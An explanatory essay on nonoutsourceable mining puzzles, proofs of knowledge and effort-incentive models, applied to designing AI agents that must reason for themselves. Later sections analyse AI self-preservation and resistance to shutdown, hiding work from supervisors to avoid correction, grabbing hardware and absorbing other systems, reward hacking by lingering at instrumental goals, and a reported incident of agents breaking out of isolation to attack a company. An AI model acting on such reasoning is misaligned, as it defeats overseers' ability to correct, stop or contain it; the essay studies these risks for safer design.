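Strong nonoutsourceability concerns what a stolen solution looks like, but a pool operator can also use the time it appeared to look for the thief. Bitslog's *Theoretical and Practical Nonoutsourceable Puzzles*, a blog post about a draft of the original paper, describes an operator who tells each worker which numbers to try and in what order, and demands his best result every second. When a block (a batch of transactions with its winning solution) appears from outside the pool, she repeats the pool's last second of work to check whether one of her workers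 had just found a winner. A worker with a thousandth of the network's power has only a 1 in 600,000 chance of finding one in any given second. Bitslog calls a match a clue and not real evidence, but the operator can expel a worker without evidence that would satisfy a court. With a block every ten minutes, checking each one would take only about a six-hundredth of the pool's power.

Bitslog also describes a cartel. If miners with more than half of the mining power refused to build on blocks from anyone outside a registered pool, all other miners would have to join a pool or earn nothing, whatever puzzle the system used.

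A worker can also put up a deposit that he forfeits if he steals. In *PieceWork*, Daian, Eyal and colleagues discuss deposits for a simpler kind of puzzle, in which the miner must sign each attempt with the private key that controls the reward. They call this kind only heuristically nonoutsourceable, because nobody has proved that the signing can't be outsourced safely. They doubt that deposits would be popular, because each deposit would have to match the whole reward. The reward was 12.5 bitcoins in 2019, according to Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019) in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*. A worker would have had to deposit that amount whether he contributed a thousandth of a pool's power or half of it.

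The cryptocurrency Ergo tried a nonoutsourceable puzzle and dropped it after more than a year. Ergo's *Autolykos* explains that large players could get round the puzzle with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that can hold a deposit and release it by fixed rules. The puzzle also didn't appeal to small miners, who have the most to gain from a pool's steady income. Daian and colleagues may well have been right that deposits put many workers off, but a rule that only large miners can afford to get round does little to prevent concentration.

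In *Strongly Nonoutsourceable Scratch-Off Puzzles in Blockchain*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2023) offer their own constructions and conclude that no existing proposal could provide strong nonoutsourceability in the real world, because operators can still hold workers to their promises by suing them or damaging their reputations. Miller had designed the encrypted solutions to defeat these threats, so the disagreement is about whether the design would work outside a proof.

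Deposits and reputations protect against theft, but some schemes discourage delegation without relying on theft. Bitslog proposes a puzzle in which every attempt uses the full text of the block, so an operator with 1,000 workers has to send it to all of them and needs 1,000 times the bandwidth of a solo miner. A deposit wouldn't reduce the bandwidth needed. The scheme works only if sending a block takes a large part of the time between blocks. Delegation among people often takes similar effort, since explaining a job can take longer than doing it, but an AI agent can pass everything it has read to another system almost instantly.

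Daian and colleagues prefer to control delegation rather than abolish it. They split each puzzle into an inner part, which the miner can safely delegate, and an outer part, which can require the reward key. Changing the relative difficulty of the two parts changes how much of the work is profitable to delegate. A designer might want a similar split for a research agent that is allowed to delegate literature searches but not the argument.

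### Proving that one party holds a secret

The Merkle tree puzzle works because a useful worker must have most of a secret. A designer might hope to use secrets more directly, by asking an agent to prove that it has the answer itself. Cryptographers call such a demonstration a proof of knowledge, and the best-known example is Schnorr's protocol. The secret is a number $w$, and everyone can see $x = g^w$, from which nobody can feasibly work out $w$. The prover picks a random number $k$ and sends $g^k$. The verifier replies with a random challenge $e$, and the prover answers

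$$s = k + e\,w$$

The verifier accepts if $g^s = g^k \cdot x^e$. In practice, the calculation keeps only remainders after division by a very large number. If $w = 7$, $k = 5$ and $e = 2$, the answer $s$ is 19. With the same $k$ and a challenge of 3, it would be 26, and the difference between the two answers is the secret, 7. Cryptographers call a protocol a proof of knowledge if an algorithm called an extractor can recover $w$ from any prover who convinces the verifier. This protocol qualifies because the extractor can rewind the prover and ask for an answer to a different challenge with the same $k$.

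But the prover can be two people. Suppose the secret is 7, split into 3 for Anna and 4 for Ben. Anna picks 1 at random and Ben picks 4, so their random numbers add up to 5. When the challenge is 2, Anna calculates 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and Ben calculates 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. They send the sum, 19, just as a single prover with the secret 7 and the random number 5 would. The verifier accepts, and an extractor that could rewind both of them would recover 7, yet neither of them knows it. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, traces the problem to the standard definition, which treats the prover as one machine even if different people own its parts.

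A secret can also be kept inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. In one of Kelkar and colleagues' examples, a voter generates her voting key inside one, using a program that will sign ballots only for a particular candidate. She can then sell a briber a guarantee that she won't vote for anyone else. She can still pass any proof of knowledge with the hardware's help, even though she can't use the key as she likes.

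Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej addressed this problem in *Individual Cryptography* (2023). By Kelkar and colleagues' account, their aim is to prove that an individual holds a key, and not a committee or a piece of sealed hardware. They assume that committees and sealed hardware compute hashes much more slowly than an individual with specialised chips, and they mainly consider a verifier who also knows the secret. (Kelkar and colleagues are presenting their own approach as more general, so theirs is a rival's description.)

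Kelkar and colleagues introduce complete knowledge, which means unrestricted ability to use the secret. They make the extractor something that a person can actually run. The prover can finish the proof only by using a particular piece of equipment over an unencrypted connection, and the traffic on that connection is enough to recover the secret. Nobody can then finish the proof while keeping the secret locked away from everyone. They give two ways to do this.

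In one method, the prover enters the secret into a trusted execution environment running a public program, which issues a signed statement that the secret has been exposed without protection. This assumes that people can't run one such environment inside another or forge the statement. The second assumption is less certain because researchers have found serious vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, a widely available trusted execution environment.

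The other uses the specialised chips that Bitcoin miners buy. The prover has a few seconds to solve a hash puzzle whose input must include a valid answer to a challenge in a protocol like Schnorr's. Each answer allows only a limited number of attempts, so the prover will almost certainly have to try several answers with the same $k$. Any two of these answers reveal $w$ to anyone watching the wire into the chip, but the verifier sees only one and learns nothing about $w$. This assumes that the chips accept only unencrypted input and that sealed processors can't keep up with them. Kelkar and colleagues estimate that the chips are more than a million times faster, and chose settings that should defeat a cheat with 10,000 processors. They built the system with an old Bitcoin mining machine that cost about $100. At the prices they give for October 2023, checking one proof on the Ethereum blockchain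 cost about $118.

Even a proof of complete knowledge shows only that *somebody* can recover the whole secret. If Anna uses a chip in someone else's machine, the machine's owner may learn the secret while she doesn't. Kelkar and colleagues consider that guarantee enough to prevent bribery, because a voter won't expose a key that also controls her money. It would be less reassuring to a designer who needs to know that Anna herself has the answer.

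### Why a deduction is easier to hand over

Now suppose the secret is the finished Sudoku grid. A proof of complete knowledge would rule out a partnership in which Anna has the top half, Ben has the bottom half, and neither shows the other. But Anna could still pass if she had copied the whole grid from the back of the book. The proof shows only that she has the digits now. It doesn't show how she got them or whether she understands why any of them belongs in its cell.

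The Merkle tree puzzle comes closer to an own-reasoning goal because every attempt requires the secret leaves. But the work consists of repeating identical attempts, which takes no understanding. Deduction can be done without a key, so Ben can work out that the middle cell is 7 and give Anna the digit, or the complete argument, in a sentence. A designer could require Anna to sign every step with her key, but her signature would show only that she was willing to sign.

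The threat of theft also deters delegation only when the helper would rather keep the prize than hand it over. A solver program has no use for a prize, and a subagent or copy that shares the agent's aims will hand it over. Kwon and colleagues found a similar gap in attempts to spread power among miners. Their conditions include that miners mustn't gain by delegating their power to others, and that one owner mustn't gain by running many machines as if they belonged to different people. Nobody yet knows how to meet the second condition without a trusted party to check identities. The threat of theft is most useful against an agent that would otherwise hire a stranger, such as another company's AI system working for its own client.

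### Weighting the test and the homework

A designer who can't tie the reasoning to a secret can still choose what to reward. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study when a score can make an agent prefer honest effort to shortcuts. Their agent has a limited amount of effort and divides it among several actions. The evaluator sees none of this, only "features" such as a test mark or a homework mark. The value of feature $i$ is

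$$F_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ji}\, x_j\Big)$$

where $x_j$ is the effort the agent puts into action $j$, $\alpha_{ji}$ is how much a unit of that effort contributes to the feature, and $f_i$ is an increasing function that may have diminishing returns. The evaluator combines the features into a score, and the agent divides its effort in whatever way makes the score highest.

Take a student with ten hours to spend. Suppose that an hour of study adds 1 point to both the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds $c$ points to just one of them. The teacher gives the test a weight of $\beta$ and the homework a weight of $1-\beta$. If there are no diminishing returns, an hour is worth

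$$\text{study: } \beta + (1-\beta) = 1 \qquad \text{cheating on the test: } c\beta \qquad \text{copying homework: } c(1-\beta)$$

Study is a best choice if neither kind of cheating is worth more than 1, that is, if $c\beta \le 1$ and $c(1-\beta) \le 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $c \le 2$. Equal weights satisfy both conditions whenever $c \le 2$, so some weighting works exactly when $c \le 2$.

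| How the student spends ten hours | Test and homework if $c = 1.5$ | Test and homework if $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Cheating, five hours on each | 7.5 and 7.5 | 15 and 15 |
| Cheating on the test only | 15 and 0 | 30 and 0 |

When $c = 1.5$, cheating is the quickest way to raise either mark, but studying raises both. With equal weights, a student who studies scores 10 and one who cheats scores 7.5. Studying is a best choice for any weight on the test from one third to two thirds. If the teacher puts 80% of the weight on the test, cheating on it scores 12, so the student cheats.

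When $c = 3$, no choice of weights makes studying the best choice, because a student who divides the time between the two kinds of cheating gets higher marks on both pieces of work than by studying. Only a teacher who sometimes gave lower grades for higher marks could favour the student who studied. When $c = 2$, equal weights make studying a best choice, but not the only one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan generalise this by asking how little effort could replace an hour of honest work without lowering any feature. In the example, the student needs $1/c$ hours of cheating on the test and $1/c$ hours of copying homework, or $2/c$ hours in total. That is 80 minutes if $c = 1.5$, which wastes time, but 40 minutes if $c = 3$, which leaves 20 minutes to raise the marks further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if no mixture of other actions can replace the honest one with less effort, some weighted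 sum of the features makes the honest action a best choice. If such a mixture exists, no scoring rule that rewards higher features can make the agent choose the honest action, so using more complicated rules than a weighted sum doesn't help. Diminishing returns change which weights work, but the limit on $c$ in the example is still 2.

Suppose the teacher adds an oral exam, an hour of study adds 1 point to that score too, and cheating on it takes separate effort. Replacing an hour of study now takes $3/c$ hours of cheating, so the limit rises to 3. With $n$ such checks, the limit is $n$.

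This works only if each shortcut helps with a single check. Copying answers from the back of a puzzle book doesn't help with grids from other sources, so a designer can discourage copying by adding such grids. A solver program helps with every ordinary Sudoku, just as skill at deduction does. If an hour spent on one shortcut adds $c$ points to every check, $1/c$ hours on that shortcut can replace an hour of honest work, however many checks there are. Once $c$ is above 1, no weighting of the checks can make honest work a best choice. The designer needs a check that the solver doesn't help with, such as giving a reason for each digit. A stronger AI system could supply the reasons too, and anyone scoring the steps would give them full marks.

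The evaluator can also lower $c$ by penalizing the agent for each call to another system. She would have to detect the calls, just as she would have to detect lookups to penalize them, and if she can do that, she could give no credit for work that depended on them. Kleinberg and Raghavan make the same point about effort in general, that an evaluator who could observe effort would reward the right kind. They don't recommend hiding the scoring rule, because people can learn a lot about it from the decisions it produces, and secrecy favours insiders.

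The model assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, and that the agent knows the scoring rule and responds perfectly. In the later model of *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), the agent may not fully understand the rule or how its efforts affect the features. It also tries only to pass with reasonably high probability rather than keep working for a higher score, which is probably closer to how most students behave.

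A mistake about $c$ could have serious consequences, because the agent's behaviour can change abruptly at the limit. Suppose the teacher sets equal weights when $c$ is 1.5, and a new tool then doubles $c$ to 3. The student goes from studying for all ten hours to not studying at all, although neither the grading nor what the student wants has changed.

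## Risks that remain when the agent must reason for itself

An agent that wanted to do its own reasoning wouldn't care how much easier cheating had become. Suppose training somehow produced such an agent, with exactly the goal the designer intended and none of the long-term aims that an agent might pick up even when an overseer approves every step. It would never copy an answer, hire help or run a solver. It could still do a good deal of harm, because its goal specifies who does the reasoning but almost nothing else about how the agent behaves.

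### Harmless goals and useful means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programs it to. He calls these tendencies "drives" and expects any sufficiently advanced system to have them unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

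Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot whose utility function rewards it for winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its utility function doesn't penalize robbery or even murder.

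According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Nick Bostrom later defended the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine whether this is true, even for desires picked at random. Here the final goal is known, so the narrower question is whether wanting to do its own reasoning gives an agent reason to pursue these intermediate goals.

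A well-known example suggests that an agent can still be dangerous when it must reason for itself. Alignment Forum's *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. The idea may come from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, though in his version the machine takes over only the earth's resources.

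Requiring an agent to find a proof itself wouldn't make it safe. The agent would have no reason to steal a mathematician's proof, but it would still have reason to acquire more hardware, because reasoning it does on extra computers is still its own. The requirement can even create the incentive to acquire hardware. If a proof is already in a library, an agent that only needs a proof will read it and stop, while an agent that must find one itself still needs the computers.

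Present AI systems show some of this behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR and Redwood Research investigated, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents had worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, often because they thought it might be generally useful to the group. Nothing suggests that the agents cared who did the thinking, so the incident is evidence about drives in general and not about own-reasoning goals.

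### Why the agent might resist being replaced

An own-reasoning goal could make the motive to stay running stronger than usual. The argument has three premises:

1. Only this agent's thinking counts towards its goal.
2. The agent can't think unless it continues to exist.
3. No successor's thinking counts as this agent's.

If all three are true, switching the agent off for good defeats its goal, however well somebody else then does the job.

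In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro starts from the goal of playing good chess and concludes that a robot with this goal should try not to get turned off. This goal partly resembles a goal of reasoning for oneself, because the robot has to do the playing itself. If it only wanted somebody to play good chess, it could let a better player replace it. The LessWrong Wiki gives a weaker reason for self-preservation, that an advanced AI will *probably* be the best entity to achieve its goals, and acknowledges that the weaker of two AIs with the same goal may destroy itself in favour of the stronger. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did something similar when they sacrificed their own computing environments to pass information to the others.

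Suppose an agent will deduce a Sudoku grid with probability 0.6 if people leave it running. If they switch it off, another system will try the grid instead. The table shows how much staying on adds to the chance that the agent's goal is met.

| Chance that the replacement solves the grid | Gain from staying on, outcome goal | Gain from staying on, own-reasoning goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
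| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

With an outcome goal, the agent should welcome a replacement that is better than it is. With an own-reasoning goal, it gets nothing from the replacement's success. (Both columns assume that the agent can only deduce. An agent that was free to copy the grid from a book would gain 1 from staying on if nobody else was going to solve it, so an own-reasoning goal doesn't always make the motive stronger.)

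The argument gives the agent a reason to stay on, but not necessarily an overriding one. If the agent also cares what its designers want, that concern may matter more to it, and its safety will depend mostly on that concern, much as the safety of a maximally curious AI would depend on whether it cares about people.

### How much of the argument survives

Whose reasoning counts as the agent's own depends on where the designer draws the agent's boundary. Omohundro expects systems to protect themselves by making copies, or proxies that promote the same goals, and spreading them over different places. A proxy's deductions are worthless to an agent whose goal requires its own reasoning. But if the designer defines the agent as its program, a copy's deductions count, so the agent needn't mind losing one instance and has a reason to hide others. If copies don't count, the agent has much less reason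 to spread, but each instance is irreplaceable from its own point of view. Moving the boundary can trade one problem for the other, but it can't remove both.

The second premise requires only that the agent continue to exist, so it allows interruptions. An agent that expects to be restarted with its memory intact can accept a pause, since it will resume its deduction where it left off. The premise therefore supports resistance to deletion, but it supports resistance to being switched off only when the agent doubts that anyone will turn it back on. Operators could reduce that doubt by storing the agent's state and building a record of restoring agents when they said they would.

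The designer may regard an updated version of the agent as the same agent. In that case, the agent has no reason to resist an update that improves its deductions, but it would still resist one that made it content to ask for help. Omohundro's chess-playing robot similarly resists anyone who tries to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

The designer can also limit the task. The goal of Omohundro's robot is to win as many times as possible, so it is never finished. An agent whose goal is to deduce one particular grid has met that goal once it fills the last cell, and nothing that happens later can change that. But the agent may not be certain it has succeeded. It can check the digits in a minute, but it also has to establish that it deduced them and didn't take them from a grid it half remembers from training. If it maximises the probability of having met its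 goal, it could use years of time and a lot of hardware to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%. A small penalty for time would prevent this. If each hour lowers the agent's score by 0.01 and another hour of checking adds only 0.005 to the probability, the agent stops. The penalty matters more for the stone tool, because the evidence may never settle whether the agent has succeeded.

A deadline shortens the period in which the agent might resist interruption but gives it more reason to resist during that period. If only reasoning done before five o'clock counts, the agent has no reason to stay on after five. But a two-hour pause at three o'clock, which would otherwise only delay the agent, now prevents it from completing the grid.

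Another possibility is to make the goal conditional, so that the agent must solve the grid itself if people leave it running. Suppose the agent has a 0.6 chance of success. If it scores 1 for deducing the grid and also 1 for being switched off, since that isn't a failure, it will try to get someone to switch it off. If shutdown scores 0, it again has a reason to resist shutdown. It is indifferent only if shutdown scores exactly 0.6, and the designer has to keep adjusting this figure as the chance of success changes. Once the agent has filled in half the grid and its chance has risen to 0.9, for example, a score of 0.6 gives it a reason to resist again. An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the off switch working.

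These replies answer most of the argument when the goal is to solve one Sudoku on one computer. The argument remains strong for goals the agent can never finish, such as solving as many puzzles as possible or understanding the universe.

### Easy puzzles and more hardware

An agent that wants to deduce as many grids as possible will look for easy ones. A grid with a single empty cell takes one trivial deduction, and there are 81 such puzzles for every completed grid, or about $5.4 \times 10^{23}$ in total. The agent can write a program to produce them. It could even solve the same grid repeatedly by erasing its memory of the answer each time, and every deduction would still be its own. An agent that wants to settle questions about stone tools could bury some tools, delete its record of where they went, and dig them up again.

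Omohundro's chess robot counts only wins against *good* players, but it can still seek easy wins. Someone has to define "good", and the robot can look for opponents who meet the definition but play badly. Weighting puzzles by difficulty has the same problem. If the designer measures difficulty by time, the agent gains by thinking slowly, and if the designer measures it by effort, the agent gains by making itself a worse solver. It is safer to have someone else choose the puzzles and to list them in the goal.

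The agent might also enlarge itself. If it consists of whatever machines run its program, every machine it takes over becomes part of it, and whatever that machine deduces counts as the agent's own work. Hardware is then one of the few things worth buying, because the agent can't meet its goal by buying the answer, as an agent with an outcome goal could.

Worse, a ban on asking other systems can give the agent a reason to absorb them. The agent mustn't send its grid to a stronger AI model, but if it could merge that model into itself, the model's deductions would become its own. The designer can prevent this by specifying the machine and the program, though this makes the agent harder to move or upgrade. She can also limit how much computation the goal allows. The agent can't get around that limit by using a subagent, because a subagent's deductions don't count.

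### Rivals and helpers

An own-reasoning goal doesn't in itself set agents against each other, since Anna can still solve the grid after Ben has solved it. But agents do compete if each wants to solve it first, or to prove something that nobody has proved. An agent that wants to be first fails if another laboratory publishes a day earlier, so delaying that laboratory helps it as much as thinking faster. Omohundro expects a similar race for resources, because whoever gets them first can keep others from using them. He lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get what others already have.

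Even an agent that doesn't care about being first may worry about other people's answers. If an archaeologist publishes her verdict on the stone tool, the agent may come across it and then be unable to reach a verdict without that hint. To prevent this, it could avoid reading the journals or stop the paper from appearing. To remove this motive, the designer can say that accidental exposure doesn't count as failure, though she will then have to judge which exposures were accidental.

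The agent may also turn down help that other people need it to accept. Refusing a hint with a newspaper Sudoku harms nobody, but suppose someone asks the agent whether iron supplements are safe for her. It would answer correctly 60% of the time by its own reasoning and 90% of the time if it consulted a published review. If its goal is to work out the answer alone, it won't read the review, and she will suffer the consequences of the extra mistakes.

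A more serious risk is that the agent may treat correction as help. If the designer points out a mistake in row five, the rest of the solution is no longer entirely the agent's work. The agent therefore has a reason to hide its notes until it has finished, which makes it harder to supervise. The goal could allow the agent to accept data and reports of errors but not conclusions. That would work fairly well for the stone tool, where a soil analysis is clearly different from a conclusion, but less well for the Sudoku, where "row five is wrong" is both a report of an error and a hint.

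### Rewarding the means as though it were the end

A designer who wants an agent to reason might add a small reward for each step of deduction to the large reward for a finished grid. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show how badly this can turn out if the designer values the reasoning only for its results.

Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, the agent earns 0. The instrumental goal is a stage it must pass through, which costs 1, and the terminal goal is what the designer actually wants, which earns a large reward $M$. In the Sudoku version, the agent is waiting for a new grid, working on it at a cost of 1 in electricity, or handing in the finished solution. From the common state, a move succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches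 the terminal goal, after which the agent drops back to the common state. A full cycle therefore takes $1/\epsilon + 2$ steps on average and earns $M - 1$, so the best average reward per step is

$$r_* = \frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon + 2} = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

Let $M$ be 100 and $\epsilon$ be 1/100, and suppose the designer mistakenly gives the agent a reward of $M/20 = 5$ for each step at the instrumental goal instead of a penalty of 1.

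| What the agent does | True average reward | Average under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes each grid and waits for the next | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Works on one grid forever | −1 | 5 |
| Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Under the mistaken reward, the agent earns the most by working on the same grid forever. If it finished, it would have to wait about 100 steps for another chance to earn anything. Its true average reward is −1, the worst possible and lower than if it had done nothing. But if a new grid took fewer than 19 steps to arrive on average, a reward of 5 for each step of work wouldn't stop the agent from finishing.

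Marklund and colleagues generalise this with a mistaken reward $\hat{r}$ that mixes the true reward $r$ with $V_*$, the value of a state, which measures how much reward the agent can expect from there on, compared with the best average:

$$c\hat{r} + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only change the scale. $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the designer has confused a state's reward with its value. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small $\beta$ is, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. When $\beta$ is 0.1, their proof covers every case with $M$ above 900 and $\epsilon$ below 1/30.

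Designers sometimes introduce this confusion on purpose, because frequent rewards speed up learning. It can also come from the way AI systems learn what people want. When Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to stay healthy. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices assumes that they choose for the immediate reward. If they instead choose between single steps by where those steps lead, the method learns the value but treats it as the reward, so $\beta$ is 1. With $\epsilon$ at 1/100, the agent then gets stuck whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. Similarly, annotators who prefer careful deductions because care leads to right answers could teach a model to value careful deduction even when it doesn't lead to right answers.

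In a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key it needed to finish the level. The agent, which had learned its rewards from people, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that gives a patient with obsessive compulsive disorder short exercises forever, because a cured patient would no longer need it.

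An agent might also come to avoid shutdown because of how it is rewarded. Suppose the designer wants the agent to shut itself down after finishing the grid, and rewards it for each step towards shutdown. The agent may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. In Omohundro's argument, staying on is a means to something else, but here it is part of what the agent has learned to value.

Someone who does Sudokus for pleasure can value the reasoning for its own sake without confusing a means with an end. A goal that rewards the agent only for a completed grid that it deduced itself doesn't create the trap either. The danger comes from rewarding the reasoning separately when the designer wants it as evidence of ability or as grounds for believing an answer. A method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 lets the designer reward progress safely, in effect by rewarding the agent when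 it enters a more promising state and subtracting that reward when it leaves, so that the agent gains nothing by lingering.

The theorem applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for most real systems. They think the problem is likely wherever the agent can rarely get the high reward but can easily keep returning to a promising state that earns little. Research fits that description fairly well, because discoveries are rare and promising lines of work are common.

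### When a ban on delegation makes an agent safer

Much of the danger from an agent with an outcome goal comes from what it can do through other systems, such as a subagent that carries on after someone switches the agent off. If work by copies and subagents doesn't count toward the goal, switching the agent off stops the project, unless the agent has built a subagent to guard the off switch or turn the agent back on.

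Such agents would also have less to offer each other. In the Hugging Face attack, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. If each had wanted to solve its own task by its own reasoning, an answer from another agent would have been useless or even harmful to that goal. Requiring agents to do their own reasoning therefore removes one reason for them to band together, but they could still have cooperated for other reasons, such as to get more computing power.

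The most important benefit is that the designer can isolate the agent without giving it much reason to object. If she takes away web access, the solver and the other AI models, an agent with an outcome goal loses its quickest routes to the answer and has a reason to get them back. An agent that wants to deduce the grid itself wouldn't have used them anyway. The isolation provides most of the protection, and the goal makes the agent less inclined to resist it. This works only if the agent actually has that goal and isn't just obeying a rule, like Smith on his way to the concert.

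An agent with a single grid, a fast enough computer and a small time penalty has little use for anything outside its box. The agent that studies the stone tool is harder to isolate because it needs photographs, soil analyses and perhaps another section through the sediment. If it can ask someone to dig, it can also ask them for other things.
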